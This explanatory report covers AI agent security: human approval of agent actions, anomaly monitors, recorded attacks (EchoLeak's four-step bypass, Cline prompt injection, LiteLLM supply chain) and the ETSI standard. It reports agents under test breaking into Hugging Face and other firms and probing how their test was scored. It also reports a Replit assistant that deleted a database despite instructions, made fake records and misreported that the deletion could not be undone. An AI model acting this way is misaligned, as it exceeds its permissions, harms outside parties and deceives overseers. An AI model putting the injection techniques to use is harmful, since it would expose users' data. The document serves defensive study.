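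Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real project, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The effect of session length is harder to interpret, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

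### Older studies of warnings

People ignored permission requests long before AI agents existed. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

Warnings that interrupt people can work better, depending on their design. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but about 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap.

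Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research on habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. When the warning concerns an agent, this is often called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What they reported | Share |
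|---|---|
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |

Respondents could choose several answers, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, but most respondents at least try to save their attention for actions that could do damage. A forged invoice is hard to catch this way because it looks like a routine one.

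### What approval rates cannot show

Usage records cover far more decisions than any experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone cannot prove it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same rate but would catch only about one dangerous request. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as in the test with planted commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous, because the users may have become careless or the agent may have improved.

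Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also leaves more room for disagreement, so a user can reject one that is safe.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the next stop.

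Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. It therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The records are consistent with such a switch, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption also doesn't mean that the user caught a dangerous action. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

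The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these judgements from the text of each request, and checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not see safeguards in the rest of a customer's system. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where programmers, unlike a firm sending a bank transfer, can usually test their work before it takes effect.

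Approval also fails when people switch it off or cannot understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent had standing permission to act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing the command `python3 setup.py` but not what that script would do. Some reports had both problems.

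### Calibrated trust

Comparing how often people accept a system's right and wrong answers is a simple test of whether their trust in it is calibrated. If a clerk accepts 95% of correct invoices and 95% of false ones, the clerk's approval gives no information about whether an invoice is correct. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on everything approved about 94% of necessary actions and 40% of the others, a gap of 54 percentage points. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If they approved harmless ones at the 97% rate seen in ordinary use, their gap was 11 points.

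One possible reason for the difference is that Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, while the testers had to interpret commands. The people and tasks also differed, so the comparison can only suggest an explanation.

People can also think they are being vigilant when they are not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when it caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Many checked the code with general tests that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

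People also make the opposite mistake and reject a system they should use more. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A clerk who catches the assistant in one error may go back to doing everything by hand.

The evidence on explanations as a remedy for both mistakes is discouraging. Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

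Confidence scores do somewhat better. In a 2020 study of income predictions, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that scores helped people rely on a model more when it was more likely to be right, but the combined decisions of person and model did not become more accurate. A score can help the final decision only if the person knows something the model doesn't. It helps little against an attacker who can search for inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

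Making people think first has a clearer effect. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation, but people liked them less. At the firm, the clerk could type the account number from the supplier's file before seeing the one on the invoice. This would take longer than clicking "approve", and clerks might well resent it.

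### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

People often have no time to approve each action of a vehicle or robot, so the machine acts by itself and a monitor determines when a person should take over. Engineers first define the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to be safe, such as dry motorways by day. The monitor then checks for inputs unlike those the system was built or trained for, which is called out-of-distribution detection.

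Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to explain what can go wrong:

- A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data contained too few examples.
- Another sign appeared in the training data, but the model failed to learn it.

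A monitor can examine a model's inputs, uncertainty or outputs. The simplest kind compares an input with the training data. Suppose the training pictures have an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A night-time picture with a brightness of 0.15 is 3.5 standard deviations below average, so the monitor raises an alarm. Checking brightness alone would not detect a strange sign in bright daylight, so real monitors have to combine many measurements.

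After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. It can ask the driver to take over, or it can switch to a simpler controller, such as one that only keeps the car in its lane while slowing to a stop. The simpler controller can do less, but engineers can test it more thoroughly. Stopping can also be dangerous, especially in a fast lane.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless handovers. If a monitor makes 1,000 checks an hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of them, the driver faces about ten needless handovers an hour. If the car meets an unfamiliar situation once in ten hours and the monitor always detects it, the driver will still get about 100 false alarms for each real one, which is likely to teach drivers to ignore alarms.

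At 1,000 checks an hour, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000 checks to reduce needless handovers to one in 100 hours. Engineers could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor would then miss more real problems. They could also require three alarms in a row, but the third check comes about seven seconds after the first, by which time the car may have hit something. A dirty lens can still cause many false alarms in succession.

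Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar fallback. In a test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%. When these checks block an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. It hands over to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms don't interrupt the user.

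A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs is a poor detector of attacks. An adversarial example may differ from an ordinary photograph by only a few brightness steps, and a forged invoice is made to look familiar. An attacker could also trigger the monitor by putting a strange object beside the road to make cars stop.

### How quickly drivers take over

A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, understand the traffic and act. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They took longer when they had been busy with another task. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 53 metres in the shortest time and more than 700 metres in the longest. A system designed for the average driver will therefore hand over too late for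 some people.

People react faster in emergencies, but not necessarily correctly. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested 76 drivers on a track. The drivers supervised a car that steered and braked very reliably until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the car's limits and reminders to watch the road did not prevent these crashes. The drivers who crashed had received no request to take over and apparently expected the car to act.

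That finding casts doubt on defences that only keep people watching. A clerk can look straight at a false account number and assume the software has already checked it. But the firm, unlike the driver, can usually delay a payment while the clerk telephones the supplier.

### Fewer and better-informed requests

Human approval is valuable because a person may know things that no security rule can capture. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, a mistake the user would not have made. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are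 high.

The experiments show that people rarely review requests carefully when an agent keeps asking for approval, but they also suggest that reducing the number of requests won't be enough. In Yan's study, people who faced 10 requests did no better than people who faced 18. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to tire.

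Most proposals therefore also change what the agent asks the user. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users reject a whole approach instead of one step. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because these may only reflect fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues propose asking the user to endorse a whole document.

Other designs use fixed rules to settle the easy cases. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that allows, denies or asks the user about each action. It made the intended decision in 13 of 14 scripted tests, and in the other it blocked a deletion it should have asked about. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether users would judge the remaining requests well. Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, which suggests that such rules won't save much attention unless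 someone sets more of them to "allow" or "deny".

The firm's choice is easier because payments to new bank accounts can be separated from the rest. Suppose the assistant pays 200 invoices a week and five name a new bank account. Ordinary code can let the other 195 through if the account matches the supplier's file and the sum is within a limit. The clerk then has five requests to judge, each showing the old and new account numbers side by side, and can call the supplier on the telephone number already on file. The clerk may still miss something, and the firm couldn't tell this from the approval rate, so it could occasionally add a harmless fake request and record whether the clerk rejects it.

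## Recorded attacks and surveys of organisations

Experiments show which attacks can work, but not which ones people use outside the laboratory. Evidence of actual use comes from victims, security companies and developers who choose to publish what happened. Their reports cover malicious attacks, demonstrations by researchers that a real product can be attacked, and failures with no attacker.

Catalogues often mix malicious attacks with those carried out by academics. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed "real-world" cases, mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and pointed out that academics had carried out some of them without malice. From those cases, it is hard to tell who would want to carry out such an attack maliciously, or how large the risk is.

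### Tay

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its replies to each person. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating racially and politically charged remarks within hours, and later produced its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, took Tay offline within a day, and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

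Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of poisoning by users, though not an entirely clear one. Tay repeated some messages because users told it to, which involves no learning, and Microsoft did not explain how much of the rest came from what Tay had learned. The harm was a stream of offensive messages and some embarrassment for Microsoft. The case is better evidence that hostile users can turn up within hours of a launch than that they can retrain a model.

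### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software reach many companies' language models through one interface. Dozens of tools for building agents depend on it. In March 2026, attackers published versions of it that contained malicious code. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their own work. Security companies have pieced together the sequence:

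1. In late February, an automated bot called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from Trivy's code repository, according to Integrity360.
2. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used its remaining access to release a tampered version of Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's developers had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so their system ran the tampered one. It stole the token they used to publish new versions of LiteLLM.
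4. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to several other packages, including telnyx, which was compromised three days later. The malicious code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms this and names Trivy as the likely source.

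Accounts of the attack's scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked the package. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours. It also describes hackerbot-claw as the malicious code itself, which conflicts with the other accounts. PyPI runs the package repository, so its figures are probably the most reliable.

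Automated systems may download the same package many times, so none of these numbers is a count of victims. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, which would be about 258,000 in that period. Just under half of them therefore took the newest version automatically. The rest, like LiteLLM's own ready-made server package, specified an older version and were not affected.

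At least one victim supplied AI developers. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that a breach at Mercor, which provides training data, was linked to the malicious versions and raised fears about the data workflows of major AI laboratories. Meta paused its work with Mercor. But nobody has reported that the attackers altered any training data.

The attackers did not need to know anything about machine learning. If the fictional firm's assistant had used LiteLLM, they could have stolen the password to the firm's mail system without emailing the assistant.

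PyPI recommends waiting about three days before installing a new version of any package. That would have been long enough in this case, but waiting delays fixes, so PyPI advises letting security updates through at once. The delay helps only if somebody finds the malicious code in the meantime. Trend Micro reports that people noticed this code because a bug in it crashed their computers. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new packages.

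Help Net Security describes a more patient attack using postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an outside tool. Its maker released fifteen harmless versions before adding one line that sent data out, so a firm that inspected any of the earlier versions would have found nothing wrong.

In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malicious code hit software developers. The first affected more than 170 packages, according to SC Media, and reached two OpenAI employees' devices, where it stole a limited number of credentials. The malware also used the configuration files of AI programming assistants to keep running. The affected packages had over 518 million downloads in total, but this figure reflects their popularity and is a poor measure of how many computers were infected.

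### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and showed that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending one email. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked if the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer.

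Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the demonstration got past four obstacles in turn:

- A filter looked for hidden instructions, but the email was worded as a request to its human reader.
- Another filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
- The user would have had to click on such a link, but the program loaded pictures automatically, and the address of a picture could carry the stolen data.
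- The program loaded pictures only from approved websites, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch pages from elsewhere.

The email also asked Copilot not to mention it, so the user would at most have seen a broken picture.

Only the first obstacle depended on a model's judgement about hostile text. The approved list was a fixed rule, which is supposed to work even when the model misjudges such text, but it failed because it did not cover every way data could leave. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", although nobody had intended image loading to be a way of sending data. Before a firm can remove one of the three parts, it has to know all the ways its assistant can communicate.

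Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it in June, stating that it had no evidence that anyone had used it. EchoLeak belongs with the demonstrations because it has no known victim, although outsiders cannot check Microsoft's records and an attack designed to leave so little trace might be missed.

Later accounts describe EchoLeak as if attackers had used it to steal data. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) calls it an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". Even Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a working product, and say only later in their paper that the private report and the fix prevented harm.

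*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes more than two dozen flaws that one project found in AI programming assistants in August 2025 alone. Hidden instructions could make some of these assistants leak data, run an attacker's program or store false memories. These findings show that the weakness is common in real products, but not how often criminals exploit it.

### Prompt injection by real attackers

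Attackers have tried at least twice to make AI assistants harm their users. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a programming assistant, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's security bulletin states that the code never ran because it contained a syntax error, which may have protected customers more than any defence did.

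The second attempt, against another programming agent called Cline, succeeded. Cline's makers used a language model to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a demonstration in which an instruction in a report's title took control of that model and gave access to the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days later, someone published an unauthorised version. It remained available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded it about 4,000 times. Khan believes the attacker found and copied his demonstration.

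The direct harm was small, because the unauthorised version only installed OpenClaw, an agent that is not itself malicious. But the same access could have been used to steal passwords, as in the LiteLLM case. A flaw that has been demonstrated but has no known victims may also be exploited within days of publication if the fix is incomplete.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nobody had hijacked the agents. According to SC Media, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and reached private repositories and credentials. The company had to replace the exposed credentials.

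This case is unusually well documented because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An investigation published in August 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

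On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. SC Media reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and that the agent used credentials exposed this way to enter a security company's systems.

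In these failures, the system under test was itself the intruder, and the outside companies had never agreed to take part. Robustness against attackers would not have prevented the failures, because no one had poisoned the data or sent a hostile email. Protection has to come from limits on what an agent can reach. A report by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends stronger network isolation, narrower credentials, control over who may publish software, and monitoring.

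Both developers also slowed their work. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September 2026 statement *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August statement *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A pause gives developers time to add safeguards but does not show that they work.

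An ordinary customer can have a similar failure on a smaller scale. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 a programming assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. It then generated thousands of fake records and wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. OWASP argues that such accidents and attacks call for the same remedy, because an attacker would exploit the same excessive permissions. Restricting permissions does help against both, but information-flow control protects only against attacks.

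### Counting incidents

OWASP also ranks the main security risks of language-model applications. Hundreds of practitioners vote on the ranking, and the 2026 edition was the first to also use incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 contained enough detail for a program to classify them.

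Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that it would not have reached the top ten on incidents alone. It came first overall because votes counted for roughly 75% of the result, according to Cyber Security News. If votes and incidents were each scored from 0 to 1, a risk that scored 1 on votes and 0 on incidents would get 0.75 overall, while a risk that scored 0.6 on votes and 0.9 on incidents would get about 0.68.

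OWASP attributes the low count to firms fighting prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it or victims did not notice, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The records are also not all attacks, because a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anybody has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victims. Cyber Security News nevertheless describes all 7,714 records as real security incidents. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, likewise covers only what somebody has disclosed.

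OWASP's quarterly reports are easier to interpret because they describe individual cases, but OWASP selects those cases and does not claim to be exhaustive. The reports include research findings as well as attacks, and some of the attacks use AI rather than target it. For example, SC Media's summary of the first 2026 report leads with a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help steal about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The attackers were not targeting any machine-learning systems the agencies may have had.

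### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys can reach firms that never publish their incidents. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Twenty-five lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. They worried most about poisoning. The sample was small and not random, and the survey predates today's assistants, so it is useful mainly as a record of how unprepared some firms were.

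Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had been exposed to threats, but organisations had more defences if they had already been exposed or expected to become a target. A firm that has never noticed an attack may therefore have few defences, including few ways to detect one.

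Grosse also led a larger survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which compared the six most-studied kinds of attack with how 271 practitioners used AI. Each kind of attack was possible in some of the systems they described. But researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than an outsider usually would, for instance to the training data or the model.

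None of these surveys covered agents that read mail and spend money. Salerno and colleagues covered agents in their 2026 survey, but they asked about permission requests rather than attacks.

Companies that sell security products have published more recent figures, which need more caution. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had. All 600 organisations in the sample had had some kind of data breach, so the share with AI breaches is probably lower among organisations in general.

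Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, reports that 97% of the business leaders it surveyed expected a serious incident involving AI agents within 12 months. This figure measures expectations, and the company benefits if customers share them. It also reports that 57% of organisations had no formal controls on agents. Respondents are better placed to know this, but their answers depend on what each counts as a formal control.

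### The dispute over realism

The gap between research papers and practice led to a continuing debate. Grosse presented results from the practitioner survey at a research seminar in July 2022, and a group of researchers from universities and companies later wrote a position paper. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms.

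One of their case studies looked at phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The pages had got past a commercial detector that examined their appearance. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping the company's logo, that didn't require the detector's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to include the resources an attack takes. Most criminals will steal a password if that takes an hour and building an adversarial example takes a month.

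The argument is strongest where attackers cannot see or query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders usually cannot see these systems' weights or submit test inputs, and network traffic has to obey technical rules that limit what an attacker can change. The paper repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such a system, and adds that defences against these attacks are expensive and give little protection.

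The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this view. The LiteLLM attackers stole a publishing token. In the first quarter, OWASP's researchers found attackers exploiting weak identity checks, excessive permissions and suppliers, as well as flaws in models.

Some attacks, such as backdoors, are hard to notice, so simple attacks may dominate the record partly because they are easier to find. This difficulty is a good reason not to treat an empty record as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that hidden attacks are happening. On its own, it would justify worrying about almost anything that leaves no trace.

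Attackers also sometimes have the access that researchers assume. Gmail uses a model that identifies the type of each attached file and sends it to a suitable malware scanner. Google has published that model, so anyone can study it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers changed just 13 bytes of malicious files and fooled the model 90% of the time, which let them send malware through Gmail. They then developed a defence with Google's engineers, after which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may not compute gradients, but note that attackers could make random changes and keep whichever worked best. Attackers could therefore be evading models even if no recorded attack used gradients.

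Agents have also made attacks on models easier and more rewarding. An attacker can try to hijack an assistant by typing a sentence, without any mathematics, and an assistant that can make payments or publish software offers far more in return than a misclassified photograph. The balance of effort and reward, which once counted against attacks on models, now favours prompt injection. In the Cline case, for example, an instruction in a title helped someone gain the power to publish software.

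Apruzzese and colleagues' main point still holds despite these replies. Attackers usually take the easiest route, which for many firms is still a stolen password or a tampered software package. But the easiest route depends on what the system can do, so a firm that gives its assistant more autonomy may also change which attacks it should expect.

### Laboratory findings and their counterparts

Models may have been copied on a large scale outside experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. Anthropic is a competitor giving one side of the story, but if its figures are right, a determined copier might use thousands of accounts to get around a limit on each one.

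Other findings have weaker counterparts, or none that is publicly known:

| Laboratory finding | Closest case outside the laboratory | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users can poison a system that learns from them | Tay | Attack, though the part played by learning is unclear |
| A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining | No attack on a web-scale dataset known to Carlini and colleagues in 2023 | None |
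| Tiny calculated changes fool a classifier | Malware sent through Gmail | Demonstration |
| Simple changes fool a filter | Phishing pages with blurred logos | Attack |
| Hidden text makes an assistant leak data | EchoLeak | Demonstration |
| Hidden text makes an agent take harmful actions | Cline | Attack |
| Many queries can reproduce a model's abilities | Anthropic's accusation against three competitors | Claim by the victim |

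The amount of research on an attack is a poor guide to its place in this table. Researchers have studied small changes to images for over a decade, but the clearest field cases involve plain text or crude editing. Pretraining poisoning is the hardest attack to place. Experiments on it are recent, and outsiders are unlikely to discover a case because its effects may appear only with a trigger and developers rarely publish their training data.

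### Limits of the record

Nobody knows how many systems are at risk, so nobody can convert a count of incidents into a rate. Suppose one assistant has a million users and four recorded breaches, while another has 10,000 users and one breach. The first looks worse in a list of incidents, but the second has 25 times as many breaches per user. Most vendors publish neither number in a comparable form, and few record how many attacks they blocked.

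Disclosure is also selective. Researchers and security companies have reasons to publicise flaws, while a firm that has lost money to a false invoice may prefer to say nothing. Some laws now require firms to report serious incidents, which should eventually make the record more complete, though firms cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

Famous products also attract more attention. Help Net Security lists the agent projects with the most published security advisories: the automation platform n8n has 57, Claude Code 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11. A product may have many advisories because it has many flaws, because many people have examined it, or because its makers publish every flaw they fix. An obscure tool may have none because nobody has examined it.

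The invented firm would hardly appear in such a record. If a fraudster tricked its assistant into paying one false invoice, the firm might blame the loss on a clerk's mistake, and no database would list the attack. The firm can at least improve its own record by logging what the assistant read before each payment, so that investigators can find the email that caused a loss.

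## What standards and laws require, and the evidence behind them

Standards and laws determine which security measures organisations have to adopt, whether or not experiments have shown that the measures work. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. ETSI is one of three organisations the European Union recognises as makers of European standards, according to its announcement of the standard (ETSI, 2026). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

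Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. The EU's AI Act is law, but its main security rules do not apply yet. National cyber agencies and NIST have also published advice, which is mostly voluntary for private firms.

### Thirteen principles

The ETSI standard has 13 principles in five phases, which correspond closely to design, training, deployment, updating and retirement. Each principle contains numbered provisions. A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation, so an organisation can claim to meet the standard without following any of the recommendations. A count of the provisions gives these totals:

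| Phase | Principle | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
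| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 49 | 23 |

ETSI (2025) gave the same total of 72 for the standard's forerunner, a specification from April 2025.

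Only four of the 15 provisions under the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring are requirements, compared with 45 of the 57 under the other ten principles. The standard is therefore least strict about the measures that could reveal whether a defence works, perhaps because a good test is harder to prescribe than an inventory or a policy.

Duties depend on an organisation's role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator puts it to use or maintains it, and a data custodian controls the data. Most of the principles apply mainly to developers and operators. The invented firm has all three roles for its spam filter, because it trains the filter on its own mail. For the assistant, the supplier is the developer and the firm is the operator. If the firm fine-tunes the assistant on its old letters, it also takes on a developer's duties, because it has adapted a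 model.

### Recording where training data came from

The ETSI standard warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. These records can help developers find poisoned data later, but they do not prevent poisoning.

The most useful details, the address of each page and when the developer copied it, are recommended but not required. A developer who wrote only "public web pages, collected in spring 2026" could arguably meet the requirement, but could not check whether a reported page was in the data. The time matters especially for Wikipedia, because planted text may remain in an official copy after it is gone from the current article.

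Even a perfect record helps only after someone suspects an attack. The developer must then find nearly all the planted documents, and the poisoning experiments did not measure how well such records help with that search.

Developers also have to publish hashes for the model components they release, though these cannot reveal a backdoor added before the file was hashed. Attackers who can publish new versions, as in the LiteLLM case, may be able to publish a matching hash too.

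### Testing before release and after updates

The standard requires developers to run security tests on every model and system they release, and operators to test a system before deploying it. An organisation that uses a model released by someone else has to rerun the evaluations itself. Rerunning them can reveal ordinary faults, including refusals weakened by a supplier's fine-tuning, but tests without the right trigger will probably miss a backdoor. The standard does not specify which attacks to try, how much effort to make or what result counts as a pass. It recommends independent testers but does not require them.

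The wording is weaker for updates. Testing before release is a "shall", but developers only "should" treat a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and test it again. A developer in a hurry could cite this recommendation as permission to skip the tests. A strict auditor might reply that every updated version is itself a release and must pass the same tests, but the separate recommendation would then be unnecessary.

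The standard does not define "major" either. A developer who judged updates by the amount of new data would call fine-tuning on ten examples a minor update, though that was enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

The firm faces this problem every week when it retrains its filter. The standard requires organisations to check and clean their data, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. So the firm has to check each week's messages, but it is less clear whether it has to test the retrained filter. In the gradual attack on the word "tender", each message could pass as ordinary spam. Comparing the new filter with a trusted older version would reveal the attack, but the standard only recommends this kind of test.

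The argument for this leniency is that a full security test every week could cost more than a small firm can afford and could delay urgent fixes. But the standard could have required a short regression test after every update and a full test only after major ones.

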